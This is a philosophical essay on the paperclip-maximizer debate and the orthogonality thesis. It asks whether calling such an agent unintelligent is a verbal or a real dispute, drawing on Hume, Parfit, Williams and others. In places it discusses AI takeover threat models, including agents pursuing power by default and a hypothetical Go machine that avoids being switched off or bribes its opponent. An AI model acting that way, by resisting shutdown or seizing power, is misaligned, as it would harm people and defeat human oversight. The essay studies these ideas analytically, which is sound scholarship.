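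- The mistake claim: an agent with that final goal is making a mistake in having it, even if all its beliefs about paperclips, people and physics are true.
- The danger claim: such an agent could do people enormous harm.

The possibility claim is true if even one possible design fits it. Yudkowsky allows that some designs could not pursue paperclips, such as the theoretical AIXI-tl, which can care only about its own sensory data, but he does not count these as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. Some goals are real exceptions. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, concedes that it is false if taken literally, since some goals, such as wanting to be an idiot, concern the agent's own intelligence. Yudkowsky adds goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. Making paperclips is not a goal of either kind.

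The correction claim is a forecast, and it can be true even if the possibility claim is also true. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one corner, but nobody expects it to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a defender's wording for blurring this difference. The defender probably meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but readers would more naturally take him to mean that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation. Someone could accept the claim about impossibility and still expect that no paperclip maximizer will ever exist.

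The correction claim is also independent of the mistake claim. According to Häggström, morality would turn a paperclip maximizer from its course only if an objectively true morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and knowing it compelled the agent to act on it. If only the first condition held, the machine could be making a terrible mistake and never correct it. Machines might also avoid the paperclip goal even if no final goal is mistaken. Heylighen thinks that language models, which learn from human writing, pick up human values along with human knowledge. He imagines asking such a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, when some technique could turn living tissue into paperclips. He is sure that the model would never propose using people as raw material, because the idea is alien to nearly everything in its training. This prediction does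 not depend on an objective morality.

People can state the danger claim without calling anything intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the worry that if an AI agent gained great power, it would probably achieve its final goals, and those goals might well be catastrophic for humanity. The agent need only be very good at achieving its goals.

### Which of the four belong to the original argument?

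If a claim passes Chalmers's check, finding out whether it is true should also settle whether the original sentence is true, and not merely by settling what "intelligent" means.

People can still disagree about whether an agent with a foolish goal could plan superbly when the word "intelligent" is removed. Suppose an objector says that a truly intelligent agent could not want only paperclips, because nothing so obsessive could plan well. If he became convinced that such an agent could plan superbly, he would have to give up his claim. A defender who became convinced that no such agent was possible would have to accept the objector's claim, with "intelligent" in the defender's own sense. Neither would have changed their view of what the word means.

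The correction claim passes only if both sides read "could not" as a forecast. An objector who relied on the forecast and came to think it false would withdraw the claim. A defender who came to think the forecast true might still reject the claim, because they think a paperclip maximizer is possible in principle even if nobody will ever meet one. They would then be arguing about the word "could". If they also drop that word and say "in principle" or "in practice" instead, they can see whether they disagree about the forecast.

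Deciding whether a final goal can be mistaken could settle the dispute only if the answer is no. Suppose an objector refuses to call the machine intelligent because its goal is worthless. If she became convinced that no final goal can be mistaken, she would lose her reason for refusing. But a defender who became convinced that the machine was making a mistake could still call it intelligent because, on Bostrom's view, a superb planner might be blind to such truths. The two would then agree that the machine was brilliant at planning but wrong about what to plan for, and would disagree only about whether to call it intelligent.

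The danger claim fails the check. An asteroid could do people enormous harm without being intelligent, and a brilliant chess program that does nothing but play chess could do almost none. Chalmers distinguishes a disagreement that explains what another dispute is about from one that only provides evidence in it. Two people may disagree about whether mice are conscious because they disagree about how mice behave, but that doesn't make behaviour what the argument is about. In the published exchanges, people usually argue from capability to danger rather than from danger to capability. Critics such as Pinker and Heylighen doubt the danger partly because they doubt that anything so single-minded could be so capable. One exception might be an objector who would call anything intelligent if it could outwit every government on Earth. For that person, an argument about danger is largely an argument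 about skill, and so about the possibility claim.

### Three objectors

Suppose three people, Nell, Frank and Mira, all say that a truly intelligent agent could not have making paperclips as its final goal. The defenders they argue with accept the possibility and danger claims, reject the correction claim, and disagree among themselves about the mistake claim.

Nell and the defender agree that the paperclip maximizer is possible, that it could be deadly, that it would not reform itself, and that it would be making a mistake, but Nell won't call it intelligent. Without that word, they have nothing left to argue about. Hirsch's test, which extends each party's usage to a whole community, gives the same result. If everyone used "intelligent" for intelligence-2, the defender would accept Nell's sentence, and if everyone used it for intelligence-1, Nell would accept the defender's. Distinguishing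 the two senses, as James recommends, also ends the dispute.

Nell might protest that she is talking about what intelligence really is. She would then be like people who agree about both kinds of freedom and still ask which one *is* freedom, and Chalmers's reply to them applies to her too. Pinker's remark about artificial stupidity sounds like something Nell would say, although elsewhere he makes predictions that she would not.

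Frank denies the possibility claim. He thinks that a system that judged everything by its yield of paperclips would be bad at many things, including making paperclips. Heylighen holds the most similar published view. He argues that forcing a system to pursue one measure would cut off lines of thought that don't directly serve it, and so make the system worse at finding solutions, even for its own goal. He also thinks that no agent could list everything that might get in its way, from rust and termites to software bugs and sunspots, and that the remedies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would introduce rust.

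Frank and Heylighen can both say all this without the word "intelligent". Hirsch's test confirms that the dispute is real. Frank would reject the defender's sentence even in a community where "intelligent" meant intelligence-1, because he thinks no agent very high in intelligence-1 could be so single-minded. Drawing James's distinction would only clarify what he and the defender disagree about.

Frank might instead grant the possibility claim and assert the correction claim. Müller and Cannon come close to this position. They grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible, though they worry that such skill would seem to require an understanding of agents, intentions and ethical reflection. They expect a generally intelligent system to be able to question its goals and perhaps revise them. A defender who thinks such a system would keep its goals disagrees with them about what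 it would do. By Hirsch's test, this dispute is not merely verbal, because the defender would reject Frank's sentence even in a community where "could not" meant "in practice will not".

Mira grants the possibility claim and does not expect the machine to reform itself. She won't call it intelligent because she insists that it is making a mistake. If the defender she is arguing with also thinks it is making a mistake, their dispute is merely verbal, like Nell's. But some defenders think that a final goal is not the sort of thing that can be mistaken. Mira and these defenders really do disagree, and they can state their disagreement without mentioning intelligence.

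Hirsch's test misses part of the disagreement between Mira and this defender. In a community where "intelligent" meant intelligence-1, Mira would accept the defender's sentence, because she grants the possibility claim. In a community where it meant intelligence-2, the defender would think that no agent could be intelligent, because he thinks there is no worth for agents to detect. He would then have to accept Mira's sentence too, but only as vacuously true, like "No unicorn has ever won the Derby." The test would correctly class their dispute over the sentence as verbal, but it would miss their disagreement about the mistake. The method of elimination does better because it makes the parties look for other sentences to disagree about.

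| Objector | What is left without "intelligent" | Hirsch's test | After James's distinction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nell, who agrees with the defender about all four claims | Nothing | Verbal | Nothing to dispute | Merely verbal |
| Frank, who denies the possibility claim or asserts the correction claim | What very capable machines can do, or will do | Not verbal | The dispute continues | Real |
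| Mira, facing a defender who agrees that the machine is making a mistake | Nothing | Verbal | Nothing to dispute | Merely verbal |
| Mira, facing a defender who thinks that no final goal can be mistaken | Whether the machine is making a mistake | Verbal, for the original sentence | The dispute continues, about mistakes | Partly verbal, with a real dispute behind it |

Chalmers notes that a dispute can be bedrock relative to one expression and not another. An argument about whether mice are conscious may be bedrock with respect to "conscious", but clearly not with respect to "mice". Mira's dispute is certainly not bedrock with respect to "intelligent", since she can restate the important part of it without that word. It is much harder to say whether it is bedrock with respect to "mistake".

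All three objectors would accept the sentence "A truly intelligent agent would never devote itself to paperclips," which can hide how little they agree. Frank thinks the machine Nell fears could not exist, but if they both said that sentence on a panel together, the audience would think they were allies.

### A question to put to both sides

Most objectors have not sorted their views into four claims and would find it tiresome to go through the list. You can usually learn most of what you need by asking them, "If somebody built such a machine, would you withdraw your claim, or only decline to call the machine intelligent?"

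If the machine ran companies, won elections for its candidates and built power stations around the sun, all to get more paperclips, Frank would have to withdraw his claim. Nell and Mira would still refuse to call it intelligent. Their cases differ in whether the defender agrees with them that the machine is making a mistake. Nell's defender does. If Mira's does not, she and the defender should discuss mistakes rather than intelligence.

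Frank can say what he would do even if he thinks the machine is impossible, just as a mathematician who is sure that a conjecture is true can say that she would give it up if someone found a counterexample. The question is what Frank's claim commits him to, so it does not matter that nobody can build the machine.

Yudkowsky describes some replies to the paperclip maximizer as "No True Scotsman", after the story of a man who claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge and, on meeting one who does, says that no *true* Scotsman would. Someone makes the same move if they predict that a paperclip maximizer would be incompetent, see it build power stations round the sun, and then say that it is still not truly intelligent. They have switched from Frank's position to Nell's without admitting that their prediction failed. Nell does not make this mistake, because she has held her position from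 the start and it was never a prediction.

Defenders should face the same question in reverse. If every very capable machine built to make paperclips stopped after thinking it over, would they withdraw anything, or would they conclude that none of those machines had really had paperclips as its final goal? Häggström has given the second answer. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier to do.

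If a defender always replies in this way, no machine could be a counterexample to his view, because "final goal" now means a goal that the agent would keep even after seeing a worthier one. Häggström concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" in his reply, since it assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending. The contested term here is "final goal", and the remedy is the same as for "intelligent". The parties can ask whether the machine would stop making paperclips, and leave aside what its goal had been.

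Yudkowsky is more careful on this point. He wants the orthogonality thesis to be true in practice, not by definition. He would count it against the thesis if an agent found it especially difficult to ensure that it kept pursuing any goal other than kindness to all sapient life. Strictly speaking, if many machines gave up on making paperclips, that would refute only a forecast about what such machines will do. It would not show that a lasting paperclip maximizer is impossible, since an undiscovered design could still work. But if people had tried many different designs and all of them had given up, it would be fair to ask defenders of the thesis why they still believed in an exception.

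### Where the argument comes back

People who agree to stop saying "intelligent" often start using another word in the same way, and Chalmers advises barring that word too.

The word "stupid" is the easiest to deal with. Someone who calls the machine stupid may mean that it predicts and plans poorly, which is false, or that it lacks intelligence-2, which nobody disputes. Someone who calls a goal stupid usually means that it is a bad way of getting something else, as when a person buys lottery tickets to pay the rent. A final goal cannot be stupid in that sense, because the agent does not pursue it to get anything else. Someone who calls the paperclip goal itself stupid must therefore mean that it is not worth pursuing, which is the mistake claim.

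"Wise" looks more promising, because it gives Nell a word of her own. Chang's *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws much the same distinction as the subscripts. In Chang's usage, an intelligent system takes its goal as given and pursues it well, while a wise one asks whether the goal is worth pursuing. If a perfect optimizer fills the universe with paperclips, its intelligence is "unimpaired", but it lacks wisdom. Nell could say that a truly *wise* agent could not have making paperclips as its final goal, and her defender would agree.

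Chang discusses Frank's possible objection that a sufficiently intelligent system might already be wise. Such a system would look far ahead, consider everyone it affected and avoid losses that it could not undo, because doing so would help it to reach whatever goal it had. Chang calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis. The thesis conflates pursuing a goal prudently with questioning whether the goal is worth pursuing, both of which people call "wise". The defender can accept that a paperclip maximizer might well be far-sighted, careful about other people's reactions and anxious to avoid irreversible losses of paperclips. Anyone who says that it would also start to ask whether paperclips were worth the trouble is making a further claim, the correction claim.

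Chang replies partly by citing Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which will not persuade Frank, since he rejects it. Chang also points out that language models have become far more capable in three years and still flatter their users and invent facts. This evidence is relevant, but it covers only current systems, and flattery is quite different from a fixed devotion to paperclips. Chang's wise system does not have intelligence-2 either. It refers hard cases to people, who keep the authority to revise its values, so it need not be able to judge for itself what is worth pursuing.

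The trouble with "rational" starts from a case that Bostrom borrows from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, yet Parfit thinks the preference is irrational.

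Suppose that being rational-1 means choosing well by one's own lights. In the standard theory that Müller and Cannon describe, this means maximizing expected utility. An agent weights the value it puts on each possible outcome of an option by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Being rational-2 also requires having preferences that one has good reason to have. The man is rational-1 and, if Parfit is right, not rational-2. Bostrom need not object to any of this. Parfit and someone who thinks the man merely odd would still disagree about whether he has a good reason today to avoid agony next Tuesday, even though he does not care about it. If they stop using the word "reason", they will probably argue instead about whether he ought to avoid the agony or whether it would be bad for him, and those words are no easier to explain.

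Finally, an objector may say that a machine that truly understood right and wrong would not turn people into paperclips. Let understanding-1 be the skill at predicting moral opinions that Yudkowsky grants to his paperclip maximizer, and let understanding-2 add being moved by what one understands. Yudkowsky thinks that denying that the machine "truly" understands is another No True Scotsman. Nell would concede here. Mira would say that the machine still fails to see that killing people for paperclips is wrong, and that predicting human opinions, however accurately, is not the same as seeing this.

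Häggström reports an exchange that depends on a similar word, "realise". Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. In the usual stories, the machine realises that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that it ought to reflect on its goals. They suggest it might realise, for example, that killing all humans has "negative utility" and that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

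Häggström replies that being able to think about a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. The machine can think about whether keeping promises is better. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. People can realise only what is true, so anyone who asks why the machine does not *realise* that its goal is bad is assuming the mistake claim.

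For Häggström, whether the claims about promises and killing are true depends on what "better" and "negative utility" mean. If they refer to the machine's own goal, killing everyone has no negative utility as long as the machine wins just as many games. He allows that readers may find this definition unfair and tries two others. Perhaps an outcome is worse if it involves more violations of the Ten Commandments, or if it contains less pleasure after subtracting suffering. The machine could accept that killing everyone would be worse in both ways and reply that it cares about winning at Go. The objector and the defender could agree with all of this. But none of these definitions captures what Mira wants to say, which is that the machine's goal is bad whatever the machine cares about.

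## Can a final goal be mistaken?

Mira thinks the paperclip maximizer is making a mistake, and the defender denies that final goals can be mistaken, but both would still call some final goals stupid. People use "stupid" for several faults in a goal, and Mira and the defender disagree about only one of these faults.

### Four faults in a goal

A goal may conflict with the agent's other goals. Someone who wants to win every argument and keep his friends will probably have to give up one of these goals. Preferences can also conflict with each other, as in the example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) of preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A machine that ranked three models of paperclip this way would give up a little wire to exchange each model for one it preferred. After three exchanges it would have the model it started with and less wire. An agent with high intelligence-1 could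 find this fault because it can predict where its plans will lead.

A goal may rest on a false belief. Suppose an explorer's final goal is to stand in the lost city of El Dorado. If the city doesn't exist, he is wasting his life, and he would presumably want to know. An agent with intelligence-1 can also find this fault, since good prediction depends on accurate beliefs.

*General purpose intelligence* points out that programmers may give an AI exactly the goal they specified and realise only later that they wanted something else. A machine with high intelligence-1 could detect this by working out what the programmers had hoped for, but the mistake is theirs. Similarly, a daughter who wants to be a juggler has not made a mistake just because her parents wanted her to be a doctor. The programmers' wishes are also a poor guide to a goal's worth, since the programmers might have intended something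 dreadful and produced something harmless by accident.

Finally, a goal may be worthless in itself. Suppose some eccentric billionaires want a paperclip maximizer and build one that does what they wanted. The machine has only one final goal, so nothing conflicts with it, and it has no false beliefs. Mira thinks that it is still making a mistake. Its intelligence-1 would let it predict her opinion, but that opinion is a fact about Mira. She and the defender disagree about whether there is also a fact about the value of paperclips that anyone could detect.

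### Hume's argument

The best-known argument for the defender's side comes from David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume thought that reason judges only whether things are true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world and can represent it wrongly. A passion, Hume's word for desires and emotions, does not represent anything. He wrote that his being angry no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion therefore cannot be false, and reason cannot contradict it.

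Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on believing in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgment, not the passion. If someone convinces him that a fruit he longs for does not taste good, his longing stops. But if a passion involves neither error, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. It is not contrary to reason, he wrote, "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". By this standard, preferring paperclips to the whole world is not contrary to reason either.

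Parfit replies that a desire might have some fault other than falsehood, because people have reasons for acting as well as for believing. When someone reads a book, her reason is usually something about the book, such as its wit, and not simply that she wants to read it. Parfit thinks that if nothing about an object makes it worth wanting, a desire for it gives no reason to act and is open to rational criticism. Hume could still answer that the wit is a reason only because the reader enjoys wit. But he would need a further argument, because Parfit denies his claim that reason judges only truth and falsehood.

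Hume's argument proves more than most defenders of the orthogonality thesis believe when they borrow it. None of the three circular preferences is false, so by Hume's standard none is contrary to reason. He even says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what we admit is our lesser good. A defender who regards circular preferences as a defect must mean that they stop the agent from getting what it wants. Mira cannot use this standard against the paperclip maximizer, because the standard takes the agent's final goals as given. But a defender who accepts it can no longer say that a desire is beyond criticism just because it cannot be false.

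Hume also had an explanation of why people believe that reason condemns certain goals. Calm passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, move people while producing so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. If he was right, Mira's conviction that paperclips are worthless may be a calm passion that she has mistaken for an insight, and the same could well be true of many people who call the machine stupid. But people might have calm passions for things that really are worth having, so the explanation does not show that nothing is worth having.

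### Parfit's man and his Tuesdays

Parfit argues that a desire can be open to criticism even if it rests on no error. His example is a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Offered a painful operation next Tuesday or a much less painful one on Wednesday, the man chooses Tuesday. No false belief excuses the choice, since he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. The only reason he can give for preferring the agony is that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is no reason at all, and he writes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

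Since the man is so bizarre, Parfit adds two cases closer to ordinary life. One man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about anything later. He would rather have three weeks of pain thirteen months from now than two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Another gives generously to people in trouble within a mile of his home and cares little about anyone a quarter of a mile further off. Each man draws an arbitrary line between things that do not otherwise differ. Richard Chappell (2007), in *examples of irrational desires*, similarly describes the fault as a failure to treat like cases alike.

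Many people care less about pain the further off it is. In 1984 Parfit thought this attitude perhaps defensible, but later, in an interview with the magazine *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) said that the mere fact that an ordeal would come later was no reason to postpone it, since it would be just as painful at the time and just as much one's own. Someone who postpones the dentist and accepts a worse toothache later might doubt the whole argument, because it implies that a large part of humanity is irrational. Parfit could reply that people know they do this and often wish they didn't.

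If the Tuesday example succeeds, it refutes the claim that a desire is open to criticism only if it rests on an error of fact or logic. But it does not show that the paperclip maximizer is irrational too. The Tuesday man is at fault because he cares about his own pain but makes an arbitrary exception. The paperclip maximizer makes no exceptions, since it wants paperclips everywhere and at all times. Parfit says that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. On that view, a machine that never cared about anyone might be less irrational than one that spared only the people within a mile of its factory.

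Mira would do better to use Parfit's broader principle that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. Parfit applies it leniently. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who likes the idea of parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim", though he thinks parsley in the sea would be a poor one. If a person can reasonably want parsley on the moon, a person might reasonably want a large heap of paperclips, at least briefly. The problem with the machine seems to be that it would sacrifice everyone alive for them.

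Parfit mentions the claim that everyone may be rationally required to care about morality and other people's needs, and so has a reason to help people in need whether or not they want to. If so, the machine's mistake would mainly be its failure to care about these things, and its liking for paperclips would hardly matter. Parfit calls the question controversial and leaves it open. Mira has to answer it, because the example of the Tuesday man does not settle it.

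### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Chappell (2009) explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Street distinguishes two people readers might have in mind.

The first man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is content with the operation he has booked for the next day, and on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to get out of it. This fits Parfit's description, in which he cares about pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. But it makes the case harder to judge, because readers may be reacting to how his earlier self condemns his later self to agony against his will. That would be an objection to cruelty, and it might apply even if nothing about the man on Monday were irrational.

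The second man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays as well. He has evolved, in some strange way, to have a weekly cycle in which he feels pain on Tuesdays without minding it, as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the heat of burning coals. Since pain doesn't trouble him on Tuesdays, scheduling his operations then seems sensible. Street concludes that once people imagine such a person in detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

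Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesday pain as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So he may just prefer to have his pains when they will not make him suffer, which is an ordinary preference. To test the attitude that Parfit described, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. On Tuesday it would produce intense suffering, if necessary by convincing the person that the day was Wednesday. On Wednesday it would produce only moderate suffering. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cared about Tuesday suffering all along, and if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

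This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. But Chappell's verdict on an Indy who picks Tuesday rests on intuition, as he acknowledges. Someone on Street's side could answer that readers are horrified because they picture themselves in the machine, and they care about what happens to them on Tuesdays. This will sound like an evasion to people who feel sure that intense suffering counts against an option on any day, but people who think that things matter only because someone cares about them will see it as the central point.

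Street's approach seems more promising for the paperclip maximizer than for the Tuesday man. Indy turned out to have an ordinary concern about suffering underneath his odd one, but a paperclip maximizer need not. Offered the two sessions, it would choose whichever led to more paperclips. People tend to picture it as a person with a fixation, who must be bored or lonely or have something to hide. A machine might be none of these, so the reaction "How stupid!" is weak evidence that it is making a mistake. However accurately we imagine the machine, the people it harms would still suffer in the ordinary way, and Mira can base her case on that.

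### Irrational without being unintelligent

Bostrom replied to Parfit that the Tuesday man, even if irrational, need not be unintelligent. On Monday the man knows that on Tuesday he will try to cancel his operation, so he pays in advance, picks a hospital that gives no refunds and hands his car keys to a friend. This takes more foresight than an ordinary patient needs, and his attitude to Tuesdays doesn't prevent him from having it. So even if Parfit is right that he is irrational, he could still have very high intelligence-1.

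The man has only one blind spot, though, and Mira thinks the paperclip maximizer is blind to nearly everything worth caring about, so the example cannot show that an agent could lack all sensitivity to reasons of this kind and still plan superbly. Frank could raise this objection, since he doubts that anything so single-minded could be so capable, but Mira could not, because she has already granted that it is possible.

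Bostrom's answer therefore does not support the defender who says that final goals cannot be mistaken. On his view, Mira could be right that the goal is mistaken, but the mistake would not have to show up as poor planning. *General purpose intelligence* also avoids the question, on the grounds that schools of philosophy interpret moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) differently and that nobody can currently settle their disputes by experiment. It adds that someone who rejects moral realism might find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need defending, since there would be no worthier goal for an intelligent agent to discover.

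### Is this dispute verbal too?

Part of this dispute is about the word "irrational", as Parfit acknowledges. Some of Hume's followers refuse to call any desire irrational. Parfit thinks this difference over the word is trivial if they agree that some desires provide no good reason for acting. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

Parfit also watches for definitions that hide the question. On one theory he discusses, people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. A supporter might say that nobody who thought clearly would want agony on Tuesdays. Parfit asks whether this is a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, the supporter has to decide which desires are irrational before he can say what thinking clearly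 is. If it is a prediction, it is hard to check, and even if true it would not explain what is wrong with the desires that clear thinkers lack. Someone who objects that no truly intelligent agent would want paperclips faces the same choice.

Suppose everyone drops "irrational" and asks whether the man has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday. Philosophers may now be using "reason" in different senses. Bernard Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, which may include learning new facts and using their imagination, could lead them to it from what they already care about. He called such reasons internal. He was also the most influential critic of external reasons, the kind Parfit believed in, which people would have whatever they care about. Williams argued that there are none.

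Williams's case depends partly on how reasons explain action. David Sobel quotes him as saying it "must be a mistake simply to separate explanatory and normative reasons". If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for him to do it for that reason. Williams thought that if nothing the person cares about could lead him to do it, it is hard to see in what sense the reason is his. A paperclip maximizer would have no internal reason to spare a city unless sparing it led to more paperclips.

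In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) discusses Williams's arguments and reaches the opposite conclusion, that all reasons are external. He points out that people can have reasons that do not motivate them. Someone who jumps into a canal without noticing that it has frozen has a reason not to jump, although he is unaware of it. Williams could accept this example, because the man presumably wanted to stay uninjured and would not have jumped if he had seen the ice. Parfit and Williams disagree about people who know all the facts, deliberate perfectly well and still do not care.

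Parfit and Williams could agree that the paperclip maximizer has no internal reason to stop. Parfit could still say that it has an external reason, perhaps because people would suffer, and Williams would deny this. So by the subscript test their dispute is not merely verbal, provided that they mean the same thing by "external reason".

In *Normativity* (Parfit 2006), Parfit retells the philosopher R. M. Hare's story of a young Swiss guest who read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, so the young man, who was concerned about several things, could not sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks that Hare did not share one of his concepts and did not understand the use of "matters" that expresses it. On that use, suffering matters whether or not anyone is concerned about it, and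 a person can worry that nothing matters while caring about a great deal.

Hare went further and treated the argument over the objectivity of values as verbal. An objectivist says he perceives that an act is wrong, and a subjectivist says he disapproves of it. Hare thought they were describing the same experience in different words. Parfit answers that the objectivist is stating a belief, that the act really is wrong, rather than describing an experience, and some people do not believe that of any act. Similarly, a believer and an atheist may agree about what it feels like to pray but disagree about whether a god hears the prayer.

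The accusation fits Williams less well than Hare, who wrote that he did not understand what "the objectivity of values" meant and had never met anyone who did. Williams argued that external reasons do not exist, which takes some grasp of what he was denying. But he also complained that their supporters could not explain what it would be to have one. Parfit could not have satisfied him, because Parfit held that the concept of a reason is fundamental and indefinable, as John Broome reports in *Giving reasons and given reasons*. The lack of a definition is what one would expect if Parfit was right, though otherwise it is a sign that there was nothing to define.

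Some differences over "reason" are shallower than this one. Broome says that Parfit's concept differs from most philosophers' because of how Parfit relates reasons to facts. If walnuts would kill you, Broome counts that fact as a reason not to eat them, while Parfit says that the fact *gives* you a reason, but both would tell you not to eat them.

### Three verdicts on Mira's dispute

One could settle the matter by keeping both concepts of rationality, so that the Tuesday man is rational-1 but not rational-2. Parfit does not object to using several concepts. In *Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit 2001), he distinguishes what people have most reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is most rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. Someone who falsely believes that their hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, though they have no reason to.

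If Mira only wanted a word for what the machine lacks, this verdict would satisfy her. She could say that the machine is not rational-2, and the defender could agree that she had described a concept, even if he thought that nothing fell under it. But the Tuesday man still has to choose a day for his operation. His own preferences favor Tuesday, while Parfit thinks he has reason to choose Wednesday. Pointing out that there are two kinds of rationality doesn't help him decide. If Mira and the defender disagree about what he should do, or about whether there is anything he should do apart from what he wants, they have a dispute that the two concepts do not settle.

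A second verdict is that Mira and the defender have different attitudes and that there is no fact for either of them to be right about. Hare's account of "matters" and Hume's account of calm passions both suggest this. But it is an odd description of their dispute, because the defender probably dislikes the idea of a universe full of paperclips as much as Mira does. Both of their attitudes clash with the machine's, if it has any. They disagree about whether the machine is mistaken or merely opposed to them.

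The verdict also takes a side on that question, because anyone who says there is no fact about whether the goal is mistaken agrees with the defender. Mira could still condemn the machine and try to stop it, as people try to stop floods, but she would have to give up the claim that it had got something wrong. Parfit thought this would be an enormous loss. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "Normativity is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts." Many philosophers look for a position between the two. Even if Parfit was right that none exists, Mira would still need to show that normativity is not an illusion.

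The third verdict is that this is a bedrock dispute, a real disagreement that nobody can restate in more basic terms. It shows the signs that Chalmers lists. People keep explaining "reason", "worth", "ought" and "matters" in terms of one another, and philosophers have been searching for something more basic since at least Hume's time. Cohnitz would warn that a dispute can show all these signs even when the two sides have different concepts, and Hare and Parfit may be an example. Williams and Parfit are a better model for Mira and her defender, if the defender understands her claim well enough to argue that it is false.

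If the dispute is bedrock, Mira has a claim to defend and cannot defend it by defining "intelligent", but she may still be wrong. The dispute would be real even if nothing had any worth, just as people can really disagree about whether there are ghosts. Her best starting point is probably agony, since few people can sincerely say that whether it is worth avoiding depends on the day of the week. She would then have to show that the agony of others gives reasons to an agent that does not care about them. Parfit left this open in 1984, and Williams denied it.

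Mira should also decide what she means by "mistake". Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. He accepted that people can call the man cruel, selfish and brutal, and say it would be better if he were kinder. He objected only to the further claim that the man has a reason to be kinder, whatever his own motives. If Mira means that the machine is destructive and that the world would be better without it, Williams could have agreed with her. She disagrees with him only if she means that the machine has a reason to stop.

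## Would a very capable agent give up a worthless goal?

Suppose Mira is right that the paperclip maximizer has a reason to stop. The machine might still never notice the reason, just as a man with an undetected illness may not know he has a reason to see a doctor, or it might notice the reason and ignore it. Frank's correction claim is that a machine good enough at prediction and planning would see that paperclips were not worth the trouble and turn to something better. This is a forecast, so unlike Mira's claim, it is open to ordinary evidence about how machines behave.

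### The argument from general reasoning

A machine able to cover the Earth in paperclips would have worked out a great deal for itself, including some mathematics and physics, because the ability to reason about one subject usually carries over to others. If it is also true that a universe of paperclips is worthless, a general reasoner ought to find this out as it finds out other truths. The worthlessness of paperclips can't be seen or weighed, but neither can the fact that there is no largest prime number, which the machine would have no trouble discovering.

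Evolution gave people brains that helped their ancestors survive and have children, and those brains turned out to be good for number theory and for criticizing the instincts that came with them. For example, many people instinctively distrust strangers but have concluded that this instinct is a bad guide to how they should treat them. If evolved creatures can do this, a machine designed to make paperclips might also come to question its goal.

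Defenders often reply that anyone can imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. Frank can answer that anyone can also imagine a machine that surpasses every scientist on every subject except astronomy, where it insists that the sun goes round the Earth. Nobody expects engineers to end up with that machine by improving a machine's general reasoning. What people can imagine is relevant to whether such a machine is possible, but Frank's claim is about what will happen.

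Müller and Cannon support the argument with examples of people stepping back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A foot soldier works out how to carry out an order, while a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon observe that in frightening stories about AI, a chess computer already has something like the general's ability, since it has to stop thinking about the board and start thinking about its electricity supply. They see no reason why it would step back that far and no further.

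The reason may be that the adult already cared about the child and the general already wanted to win the war, so each judged a smaller aim by a larger one. The chess computer can judge an opening by whether it leads to a win, but if it wants to win for its own sake, it has no larger aim by which to judge winning. Frank needs a case in which someone drops their largest aim because they see that it is worthless. A clear case is hard to find because people have so many aims that they can nearly always judge one by another.

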